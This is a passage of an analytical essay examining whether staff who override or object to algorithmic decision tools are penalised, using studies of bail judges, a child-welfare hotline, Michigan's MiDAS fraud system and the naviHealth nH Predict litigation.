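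Many of the workers noticed that something was wrong with the cases. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the workers had picked out families who did need attention.

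Workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. The software flagged the reports with the highest risk scores for investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers sent investigators 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of the reports flagged by mistake. A 2022 reanalysis by the same researchers, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found hints that mistaken flags led to unnecessary investigations, but it had only 41 such cases.

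The fault didn't occur at random, so the affected families may have differed from others in ways that made their cases easier to recognize. The call workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers doubt whether later recruits would do as well. The study concerns miscalculated scores, so it doesn't establish that workers improved decisions when they overrode correctly calculated ones.

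The hotline result and the bail result can therefore both be right, and the same staff could produce both. Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency make 100 overrides in an ordinary month, of which 40 are right and 60 wrong. The overrides add a net 20 mistakes a month. Then a database fault produces 2,000 wrongful refusals, and the reviewers stop 1,200 of them, which offsets the mistakes added in 60 ordinary months. If such a fault occurs at least once every five years, the agency makes no more mistakes with the reviewers' overrides than without them. But an auditor who studied two uneventful years would see only a net increase in mistakes.

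For a fault like Allegheny County's, installing an automatic check for missing data would probably be better than tolerating 20 extra mistakes a month. The case for automatic checks is weaker for faults that nobody has thought to check for, and an agency can't easily estimate how common those are. Its best evidence may be its record of past failures and who noticed them first.

### Objections that accuracy data cannot settle

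Bail was an unusually good setting for measuring overrides because the law in that city told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so sympathy was not a legitimate reason to release someone. In many other jobs, staff have to consider several outcomes, but the system predicts only one.

The 2022 reanalysis cites research by Van Donselaar and colleagues on store managers who adjusted automatic stock orders. The managers took account of costs the software left out, such as the work of handling goods in the store. A sensible adjustment can look like an error when it is measured against the software's own target.

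Benefits decisions involve a similar choice about how much each error matters. The table above counted wrongful refusals and wrongful payments as equally bad. If the agency thinks a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, overriding a refusal is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 25%. At a model error rate of 2%, 27% of overrides are right, so the reviewers' overrides of refusals would go from harmful to slightly helpful. Data on the model's accuracy cannot determine whether three is the right weight.

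Disputes about fairness have the same difficulty. After Allegheny County introduced its tool, call workers sent 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports to an investigator, a gap of 9 percentage points. The 2022 reanalysis estimates that if the tool alone had chosen the same number of reports to investigate, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. People who regard investigations mainly as a burden on families will probably welcome the workers' smaller gap, but those who think investigations protect children may first want to know whether the children who needed help got it.

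Data become more useful once people agree on a definition of fairness. Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who had the same underlying likelihood of misconduct. By this measure, about a third of the judges were fairer than the score, and the judges who predicted better also tended to be fairer. So the poor predictors in that court were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness. But none of these numbers would satisfy a critic who thinks it is wrong to jail people for what they might do.

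Daniel's objection, that nobody can explain a score to a claimant, is also of this kind. If the law entitles claimants to an explanation, he is right even if every score is accurate. Otherwise, he has a political argument that managers or legislators should answer.

That doesn't mean Daniel should override every refusal he handles. Two claimants with identical circumstances would then get different decisions depending on who opened their files, which is also unfair. Objections to a system's goal or legality should be heard by someone who can change the system, but they are a weaker argument for letting each staff member decide cases as they see fit.

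### Frequent overriders and good overriders

Override rates, which an organization already has, would not have helped the court in the bail study keep sound objections and lose unsound ones. Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often judges overrode the score and how well they predicted misconduct. About six of the 62 judges predicted misconduct better than the score did. If the court had dismissed the half who overrode most often, it would have expected to lose about three of those six, and the average skill of its judges would have stayed about the same.

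The better judges differed from the weaker ones in the information they used, which a count of overrides would not show. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

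Hoffman and colleagues explain the problem with a simple model of a recruiter's preferences:

U = (1 − k)a + kb

Here a is the applicant's value to the firm, and b is anything else that attracts the recruiter, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken belief about what makes a good worker. The weight k measures her bias. She sees the test score and also forms her own impression of a. She will make more exceptions if k is high, because she is pursuing something other than the firm's interest. But she will also make more if her impression of a is accurate, because she has information the test doesn't capture. Since a high exception rate could reflect either bias or better information, the researchers inferred bias only after they found that frequent exceptions went with worse hires.

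The hiring study is still the best argument for using the exception rate, because recruiters who made many exceptions did worse on average. The researchers suggest that firms could limit discretion, especially for these recruiters, or find less biased ones. They add that limits could harm recruiters who have valuable private information. A firm that knows only the exception rate can't tell which recruiters to exempt.

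A low override rate doesn't prove good judgment either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits, so their increased agreement with the algorithm had little to do with better predictions.

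Some overrides may not be objections. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. If a worker ignores a middling score and decides on other grounds, whether her decision matches the recommendation doesn't show what she thinks of the tool.

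A manager who dismisses everyone above some override rate would therefore lose good predictors as well as bad ones, and people who object to the goal as well as people who only misread files. He would keep Daniel, who avoids overrides because of the paperwork, and anyone who approves the model's recommendations without reading them.

### What judging override quality would take

To judge staff by the quality of their overrides, the agency would first have to decide what counts as a good decision, including how to weigh different errors. It would also have to include refusals in its random audits, because auditors who examined only approved claims would find Ruth's mistaken approvals but miss the model's mistaken refusals. The office may later discover that a claim Ruth approved was ineligible, but it rarely learns that a claimant it refused was eligible unless she appeals.

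The agency should assign some claims at random. It should also compare reviewers with the model at the same approval rate, as the bail researchers did. Otherwise, it will mistake reviewers' generosity for poor judgment.

Even then, auditors might have to check around 384 of a reviewer's overrides to estimate the share that are right to within about five percentage points either way. Ruth, who makes 40 overrides a month, would reach that number in under ten months, while each of her colleagues, at 8 a month, would take four years. The office can therefore measure the judgment of frequent overriders soonest, but screening by override rate would remove them first.

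The bail researchers had about 600 cases per judge and still considered most of the estimates too imprecise to grade individual judges. The judges did differ in skill, though. If a judge's first half of cases suggested that she was one percentage point worse than the score, she was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. Evidence of this quality can justify training, closer review or a change in the rules for a group, but it is a weak basis for dismissing a particular person.

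The studies of recruiters and judges support limiting the power to override, which an organization can do without removing anyone. If a reviewer's overrides do more harm than good, the agency could let her send doubtful files to a second reader instead of deciding them herself. The agency would avoid many of her mistakes and still hear from her when the database breaks. The second reader would need the time and authority to reverse the model, because otherwise the agency would only have sidelined the first reviewer.

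## Targets and penalties for disagreeing with a recommendation

Ruth can override the model at the benefits office, but she has to fill in a form each time and still finish twenty claims a day. The second premise of the argument is that giving a system authority makes objecting harder, and rules like these can do that without anyone telling staff to agree.

Ruth's quota is 20 claims a day, and she overrides the model on about two of them. If each override takes an hour and she works eight hours, she has six hours left for the other 18, or 20 minutes each. If she overrode the model four times a day, she would have 15 minutes for each of the rest. The more often she overrides it, the less carefully she reads her other files, and a manager who looks only at finished claims won't notice.

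Managers can also make it harder or riskier for staff to override the system. They can require a supervisor's approval for an override, judge staff by how closely their decisions match the system's, or blame them more for a wrong override than for following a wrong recommendation.

### How sure a person has to be

A simple model shows how these rules work together. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a recommendation is wrong with probability p. Let c be what any override costs her, right or wrong, such as the form, the lost time and the mark against her target. Let R be the blame she bears for an override that proves wrong, and F the blame for following a recommendation that proves wrong. If she cares only about avoiding these costs, she overrides when

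pF > c + (1 − p)R

which is the same as

p > (c + R) / (F + R)

| Rule | c | R | F | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no extra cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Triple blame for a wrong override | 0 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Equal blame, and every override costs half as much as a blamed mistake | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Equal blame, and every override costs as much as a blamed mistake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
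| No blame for following the system | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Under the last two rules, she never has a selfish reason to override, however obvious the error. Real staff also care about claimants, which has the same effect as increasing F. This concern probably explains why Ruth keeps overriding when Daniel has mostly stopped.

Where most overrides make decisions worse, as in the bail court, a high threshold might help by discouraging people who are only 60% sure. But c and R discourage different people. R applies only to overrides that prove wrong, so it does little to discourage someone who is nearly certain. An agreement target is a form of c, which is the same for sound and unsound objections.

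Some mistakes can draw more blame than others, even if no rule requires it, because they are more likely to be discovered. Wrong refusals are seldom discovered in Ruth's office, so a caseworker who lets one go out is unlikely to hear about it again.

### The 1% target at naviHealth

A well-documented agreement target comes from American health insurance. NaviHealth manages rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to Medicare, the public program for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in May 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT published four investigative articles about the company, based on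 internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces the articles.

NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long they will stay in a nursing home and the date they should leave. The estimate reflects how long similar people stayed, which can differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that stays also depend on patients' family support, their homes and what they can afford. NaviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

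A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's details and follows the case. One coordinator showed the reporters the file of a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and trouble swallowing. The tool estimated 17 days. The coordinator doubted the figure, but was looking after 27 patients and had recently had 40.

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth expected coordinators in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days the tool predicted. For 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. Managers calculated the margin across all of a coordinator's patients, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay 101 days in total. A presentation to staff showed monthly results against the target, which coordinators met early in the year and exceeded in the summer.

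If a coordinator had 27 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, a one percent margin would allow fewer than five extra days among all of them. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told Senate investigators about a patient whom the tool expected to leave after 13.2 days, but who had a prescription for 16 more days of intravenous medicine. That patient alone would have used more than three times the allowance. Early departures could offset some of the extra days, because the 2023 figure counted patients who soon returned to the hospital or chose to recover at home.

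Former coordinators said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. If they repeatedly asked for longer stays, managers questioned whether they needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one who gave her name, said naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late.

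Lynch blamed the late documents on her caseload, so her dismissal had at least two stated causes, which may not have been independent. A patient who stays an extra week also stays on the coordinator's list that week, so a coordinator who often asked for extensions could fall behind on paperwork. A personnel file might then record a missed deadline, even if the extensions had caused it.

In the same articles, several former employees said the tool helped them understand what patients were likely to need, and objected only to how managers applied it. One supported its use because patients generally want to go home and risk fewer infections there. People who agree to talk to investigative reporters are also unlikely to be typical of the roughly 2,000 coordinators.

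### Complaints, appeals and approvals

By 2021, some coordinators in at least two states were complaining in internal messages that naviHealth's physician reviewers were ending payment for patients the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which traditional Medicare covers as skilled care. When some staff complained about one physician who kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the physician wasn't necessarily reading everything they wrote, and told them to keep documenting their cases as well as they could.

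A senior manager told STAT that the company had not known of these complaints and that it trained physicians to read every document in a case. But if the coordinators' account is right, objecting took extra work and often achieved nothing, which discourages people even if nobody punishes them.

Patients could appeal to an outside contractor, and supervisors tracked those appeals by coordinator. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that her appeals were too high and asking whether she had found out why patients were appealing. A coordinator who followed the prediction could therefore still get into trouble. But as Lynch understood it, managers took a successful appeal to mean that she should have done more to educate the patient, and seldom that the patient had needed more time. In the model above, F was above zero, but it rewarded coordinators for persuading patients rather than for catching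 the tool's errors.

NaviHealth also had fixed rules about who could approve care. Until November 2023, nurses and therapists who screened requests for rehabilitation had to send some to a physician, even if they thought the patient should get care. These included requests for most permanent nursing home residents, and for people with certain wounds or with dementia that affected their therapy. One current and one former employee said the physicians usually refused. NaviHealth disputed this, but said it did not know its denial rates. It said these cases were more complex, and that an internal review later found that frontline staff could handle more of them.

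All this could have happened without an algorithm, since insurers were limiting care long before they had one. The timing is some evidence that management mattered more than the software. NaviHealth was already using nH Predict in 2019, when the tool estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the seventeenth day. Former employees said they had more freedom to disagree before UnitedHealth bought the company. If they remember correctly, the tool stayed much the same while employees faced greater penalties for objecting to it, as the premise predicts when a system gains authority.

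### UnitedHealth's answer

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 4, 2026), UnitedHealth Group described nH Predict as a planning tool. An early estimate of the discharge date, for example, gives a coordinator time to arrange home care or order safety equipment. According to the memorandum, coordinators can approve care, but only physicians, whom naviHealth calls medical directors, can deny it. UnitedHealth Group maintained that these physicians judge each patient by Medicare's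 criteria and don't rely on the tool. It also offered documents to show that their pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators never deny anything. This may be a good defense to a claim about who made the denials, but it doesn't address whether coordinators were penalized for objecting. Suppose a coordinator believes that a patient needs another week. If she approves it, the extra days count against her target. If she refers the case, a physician may refuse the week without seeing the prediction. The physician would then have made the decision, as the company says, but the target would have influenced whether the case reached him.

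The tool also affects when cases reach the physician. UnitedHealth Group acknowledged that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care, but said they use their own clinical judgment to make the final schedule. The harm an early referral does depends on how carefully he reads the file, which the coordinators complained about in 2021.

### What the court ordered

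The plaintiffs wanted UnitedHealth's records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined naviHealth's staff. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to make the company produce disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees, because the plaintiffs had not shown a strong enough need for them. But she ordered it to produce evaluation, pay and discipline documents dating back to November 2017 for post-acute care coordinators, including medical directors, who make recommendations about such care.

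The judge chose a long period partly so that the plaintiffs could see what changed. UnitedHealth's own plans began using nH Predict in July 2019, and the company wanted to exclude anything earlier. She held that changes in incentives, discipline and evaluations between the periods before and after that date were directly relevant. Comparing the two periods would also test the second premise.

The records may still miss milder penalties. UnitedHealth Group told the court that managers' notes are not part of personnel files, and that a file may omit informal reprimands and the discussion behind a dismissal. If a supervisor only warned a coordinator over the phone that her numbers were high, there might be no record of it.

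Elkins did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions, which she described as a question for the parties to argue later. The plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that UnitedHealth disciplines and fires employees who deviate from the tool's prediction, even when a patient needs more care. They cite STAT's reporting the first time they make this allegation and only "information and belief" the second, so the complaint isn't independent evidence.

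The evidence that the targets existed is stronger. STAT's reporters saw them in internal documents, and naviHealth's spokesperson disputed only how managers used the 1% figure. She described it as one of several measures, based on company-wide data, and said managers did not apply it to individual patients or judge an employee by it in isolation. UnitedHealth has confirmed part of STAT's account of the tool. Two employees had told the reporters that staff used nH Predict to screen requests for care until the summer of 2023, and the company told the court that coordinators have not used it for that purpose since May 2023.

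Later events in the case have mostly concerned other matters. The court extended the deadline for producing the documents from March 30 to April 29, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, opposes a new defense based on the rule that courts generally won't second-guess prices filed with a regulator. An attachment lists a former naviHealth medical director and two other former staff among the people likely to know relevant facts.

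The court allowed the new defense on September 1 and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for the request to certify a class and made a trial possible from December 2027, though those dates may since have moved. No court has yet ruled on whether naviHealth punished staff for disagreeing with its tool.

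### Approval and blame outside insurance

Call workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline were required to get a supervisor's permission to close a report that the software had flagged, but not to send it to investigators. Even so, about a third of the flagged reports never went to investigators, so an approval rule doesn't have to end disagreement. Its effect may depend on whether the supervisor is willing to listen and whether anyone counts the requests against the workers who make them.

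The rule may still have deterred some sound objections. Workers sent on more than half of the reports that the software had flagged by mistake, and some workers may have doubted the flag but decided it wasn't worth asking for permission to close the report. To measure the rule's effect, the county would have had to waive it for a random share of flagged reports. If workers had closed a larger share of the mistakenly flagged reports in that group than in the rest, and about the same share of the correctly flagged ones, that would have shown that the rule was deterring sound objections.

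The study of judges who followed more detention recommendations just before an election is closer to a test of how blame affects decisions. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice may have to explain herself to voters if the defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out if she detains someone who would have behaved well. Elections come on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare the same judges under more and less scrutiny.

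The model predicts more agreement before an election if R rises, but voters may dislike leniency whatever an algorithm recommends, in which case the judges were avoiding releases rather than disagreement. Cases where the algorithm recommended release would help distinguish these explanations. If judges followed that advice more often too as an election approached, following the algorithm probably protected them from blame. If they detained more of those defendants, they were just being tougher.

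Restrictions on choice can also weaken people's sense that they caused the result, as in the drone experiment. Ruth overrides partly because she would feel responsible for a wrong refusal. If a quota or target made her think the decision was no longer really hers, she might lose that motive, and then a modest penalty could stop her from overriding.

### Testing whether penalties fall on sound objections

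A penalty for disagreement can fall on sound objections without singling them out. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 requests for extra days of care and find 600 sound and 400 unsound. If managers reprimand staff for 10% of requests regardless of merit, 60 of the 100 reprimands will be for sound requests. If they instead reprimand staff for 2% of the sound requests and 22% of the unsound ones, only 12 of the 100 will be. The number of reprimands can therefore be the same whether managers punish disagreement or bad judgment. To tell which they are punishing, someone has to judge the requests without knowing who was reprimanded.

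Objections that nobody makes are harder to count. Auditors would need a sample of cases in which staff followed the recommendation, including patients who went home on the predicted day. They could compare cases from before and after NaviHealth narrowed its margin from 3% to 1%, allowing for changes in how sick the patients were. If coordinators asked for fewer extensions for patients who needed them after the change, the tighter target suppressed sound objections. If they cut back only on extensions that patients didn't need, the target worked as the company intended and hurt nobody.

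The success rate of appeals may overstate how often the tool is wrong, because patients and their lawyers choose which denials to fight and probably choose the most doubtful ones. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals, and treats this as proof that the tool is inaccurate. It also puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%, a figure from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

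Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of insurers' refusals to approve care in advance and won more than 80% of those appeals. At an 80% success rate, reviewers overturned nearly 10% of all refusals. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to about 98%, if none was. That range is too wide to establish how often refusals were wrong, and the figures combine many insurers and many kinds of care.

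Appeals would be more informative if someone matched them with the coordinator's recommendation. If patients won more often when their coordinator had wanted a longer stay than when she had agreed with the prediction, her objections would have contained information that the tool and the physician had missed. Researchers could then check whether coordinators whose objections held up on appeal received worse evaluations, lower bonuses or more warnings than colleagues with similar patients who objected less. The plaintiffs' experts may be able to attempt this comparison, because UnitedHealth has agreed to produce data on the proposed class's claims and the court has ordered production of the evaluation, pay and discipline documents.

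## Dismissal, redundancy and hiring

NaviHealth's dismissal of Amber Lynch is a single case with more than one stated cause. The third premise holds only if objectors generally lose their jobs faster than comparable colleagues because a system has gained authority. No study appears to compare the dismissal rates of the two groups. The available evidence comes from a telecoms company, a state benefits agency, and employers who have said why they let people go.

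### Sales staff who pretended to agree

*Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2020) describes how sales staff at a large telecoms company lost their jobs to a technology they had quietly resisted. The two-year field study followed the company's sales department, where about 100 account managers sold to other businesses. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), the account managers took their contacts to lunches and sporting events and kept track of their contacts' family lives. Data scientists who were unfamiliar with sales then introduced statistical models that used historical data to identify what customers needed.

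The account managers said they were using the models but mostly went on selling as before, which Pachidi and colleagues call symbolic conformity. The data scientists hid how little the account managers used the models and told management that the new approach was a great success. Management adopted it fully, and the account managers eventually became redundant.

The pretense could have worked against the account managers. Suppose they make 1,000 sales a month, 950 through their own contacts and 50 by following the models. If they all claim to follow the models, management may credit the models with most of the sales and conclude that cheaper staff could make the same calls. If they openly refuse instead, management sees that hardly anyone uses the models, so the 1,000 sales are no evidence that the models work.

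The pretense would have become harder to stop the longer it went on. Pachidi and colleagues found that the account managers' pretended compliance let the data scientists claim success, and that those claims encouraged more pretense. An account manager who complained would have had to explain why she had said for months that she was using the models. Meanwhile, the company was changing its view of what knowledge mattered in sales and who had the authority to decide.

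The account managers were already used to giving management misleading records. *Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016) draws on 77 interviews over 24 months in what seems to be the same department. Management expected every customer to have a lead for each group of products, and a report listed the gaps. Some account managers entered fake leads worth one euro to get off the list. Others recorded a million-euro opportunity as 100,000 euros so that managers and colleagues wouldn't interfere. Account managers often kept more accurate figures in private spreadsheets. These tricks involved the customer database rather than the predictive models, but they suggest that management did not see clearly how its staff worked.

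Managers may also adopt a system despite doubts among the people who know it best. ETHOS Lab's *Businesses oblivious to their need for ethnographic enquiry* describes another company, where staff spent more than two years making the case for an algorithm. Its estimated economic effect was high enough to excite executives, but people who had helped develop it thought the estimate unrealistic.

The telecoms study is good evidence that staff who hide their objections to a system can help it gain authority and then lose their jobs as a result. It is weaker evidence that objectors lose their jobs faster than other staff, because the redundancies affected a whole occupation. An account manager who sincerely followed the models would probably have lost her job too. The account managers did fare worse than the data scientists, but Jackson and Chung warned researchers not to mistake this kind of clash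 between occupations for a clash of personalities.

The study also doesn't show that the account managers were right. Management had no real evidence that the new methods worked better, but that doesn't mean they worked worse. Open refusal might also have failed, or got people dismissed sooner.

### Staff cuts before Michigan's fraud system

Most of the job losses in Michigan came before the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS used automated rules that could find a claimant guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), a state report described the system as designed to operate without human intervention.

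Bridge Magazine reports that the agency laid off 400 full-time and part-time employees, a third of its workforce, the year before MiDAS launched. According to Charette in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, one of the project's aims was to eliminate more than 400 workers. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a nonprofit for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators.

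The number of fraud cases more than tripled, from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014. When the state reviewed some of the system's findings, it concluded that 93% were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. Many later accounts give this as the error rate for the whole system, including one by University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Charette reports lower figures from a fuller review:

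| How the agency decided the case | Fraud findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Some of the errors were easy to spot. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 early in a quarter and nothing after his employer laid him off. According to a federal lawsuit, MiDAS spread his earnings over all 13 weeks, so he seemed to have earned about $724 a week while claiming benefits, and the agency demanded nearly $13,000. The plaintiffs argued that anyone who looked at his file could have corrected the mistake.

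The agency can't have laid off those 400 people for disputing MiDAS's findings, because MiDAS hadn't produced any yet. It may still have laid off the people who would have disputed them. That depends on how many of the 400 were fraud adjudicators rather than, for example, phone staff, and neither Bridge Magazine nor Charette gives a breakdown.

The review's figures suggest that more staff would have helped, but they don't show by how much. Even with staff involved, 44% of the findings were wrong. If staff had lowered the error rate in the fully automated cases from 85% to that level, the agency would have made about 16,500 fewer false findings. But the agency did not choose at random which cases staff would handle. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes them as cases that the computer flagged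 first and that later involved staff and contact with the claimant. The claimants whom the agency reached may have differed from the rest.

Some of the employees who kept their jobs after the cuts noticed the problem. Gray told Bridge Magazine that agents inside the agency had warned him about the computer's decisions in 2014 and were making no progress with their employer. The agency also had a financial reason not to listen. Charette reports that its income from fraud findings and fines rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

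The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency removed a human check on its fraud findings to save money. It stopped making fully automated findings in September 2015, under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit, and then had to pay staff to do the missed checks years late. They were reviewing about 50,000 cases by early 2017, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

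### Employers that dismissed people for resisting AI

A few chief executives have said that they dismissed staff for resisting AI. Eric Vaughan of IgniteTech, a software company, said in 2025 that he had replaced nearly 80% of his staff, mostly in 2023 and early 2024. The company had paid for training and set aside every Monday for work on AI, but Vaughan said many employees resisted, especially technical staff. He said he would do it again, though he didn't recommend it to others.

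Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said in August 2025 that he had given his engineers about a week to start using AI coding assistants. He then met with those who hadn't. Some had a good reason, such as having been on vacation, and he fired the rest. He acknowledged that this was heavy-handed.

Accenture, a consulting firm, gave a different reason for letting people go. Its chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors in September 2025 that it was doing so where it thought it could not retrain them in the skills it needed. That is a judgment about what people can learn, so even someone enthusiastic about AI could lose their job.

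None of these employers said they had dismissed anyone for disputing an AI system's decisions. A coding assistant is not an AI decision-maker if an engineer decides whether to use its code. By Armstrong's account, an engineer who signed up and then rejected most of the assistant's suggestions would have kept his job. At the benefits office, the same rule would threaten Carol, who refuses to work with any AI, but not Ruth, who uses the model every day and often disagrees with it.

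Employers may find it hard to tell these people apart. *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* (Rumage, 2025) cites a software engineer who had warned about exposed data and the time it took to correct AI's mistakes. He was afraid of being called a Luddite. His concerns were partly about the quality of the output, as Ruth's are, but a manager who only counts log-ins would see a person who rarely uses the tool.

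Rumage also cites a study that found 31% of employees were working against their company's AI plans. If nearly that many people resist and still have jobs, dismissal can't be the usual response, although a survey of current employees misses anyone already dismissed.

Many other cuts have had more to do with money. The software and cloud computing company Oracle eliminated thousands of jobs while spending more on AI infrastructure. The consultancy Forrester argues in *What Oracle’s Layoffs Really Signal For B2B Marketing, Sales, And Revenue Operations* that the company's economics had changed, and that AI had not suddenly made the workers unnecessary. If a company closes whole teams to save money, it loses both skeptics and enthusiasts, so objectors leave no faster than everyone else.

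Employers' explanations aren't neutral evidence. A chief executive has reason to exaggerate how firmly he dealt with resistance if he wants investors to see a company transformed by AI, and to talk about costs and skills instead if he expects a lawsuit.

### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

Even layoffs made to save money can remove objectors faster if managers choose whom to dismiss partly by how much each person uses AI. Some former Meta employees allege something close to this. The company announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that 26 employees sued in July, alleging that Meta used internal AI systems to score and rank staff and select people for dismissal. They say the data included keystrokes, screen content, messages and records of how much AI each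 person used.

The plaintiffs had taken medical, parental or disability leave. They say the systems kept scoring them while they were away, so their scores fell.

Meta denies that AI selected anyone. Linh Doan, a human resources director, said in a court declaration that business leaders made the decisions using neutral criteria, such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure and skills. Doan also said they did not select any of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability.

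Judge William Orrick declined to halt the layoffs. He found that the plaintiffs had raised serious questions but had not shown they were likely to win, because the two sides' declarations conflicted and nobody had yet tested Meta's account. He also reasoned money could later compensate them for most of their losses, including jobs and health coverage. He asked for more information about four plaintiffs on work visas, who would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country.

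The plaintiffs don't claim that Meta dismissed them for criticizing AI, so their case isn't direct evidence about objectors. But if their account is right, an engineer who used AI little because she distrusted it would have got a low score for AI use, just as a colleague on parental leave would. The same could happen in a company where people make every decision. If managers give lower ratings to staff who use AI less, and the company lays off those with the lowest ratings, it will lose skeptics faster.

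Employees who suspect that a company singled out objectors will have trouble proving it. Reuters' *if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part* (2026) reports Orrick's observation that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". The plaintiffs had also signed agreements to settle disputes through private arbitration, which most American workers are bound to use. Because arbitration is confidential, evidence that a company had singled out objectors might never reach other employees or researchers.

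### Exemptions on grounds of belief

Some employers have formally allowed workers who refuse to use AI to keep their jobs. David Durman, an administrator at the University of Kentucky and a Humanist for 30 years, believes that handing decisions to AI reduces his ability to act on his moral responsibilities. The university had no rule requiring AI, but he wanted an exemption before it made one. He applied in August 2026 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which protects religious beliefs and some nonreligious ones, and the university granted the exemption on September 25. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *As bosses push workers to use AI* that Durman was partly inspired by Erin Maus, a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist whose employer had granted her a religious exemption in May.

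Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Groff v. DeJoy*, American employers who refuse such requests have to show that accommodating the religious practice would impose substantial costs on the business. But the belief has to be sincere, and it has to be religious or play a similar role in the person's life. Personal preferences and political or economic views don't qualify.

This protects the wrong people if the aim is to catch a system's mistakes. Carol might get an exemption if her refusal came from her faith, because the law protects such refusals whether or not the system works well. Ruth could not get one by arguing that the scores for farm workers are wrong, however good her evidence, because the law gives no special protection to people who notice a system's mistakes.

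An exemption may even stop its holder from overseeing the model. If the benefits office let Carol handle only claims that the model didn't score, she would keep her job but no longer see the model's errors. The two exemptions show that employers can tolerate open refusal, but not how often they do, since employers who reject such requests have little reason to announce it.

### Hiring and promoting people who use AI

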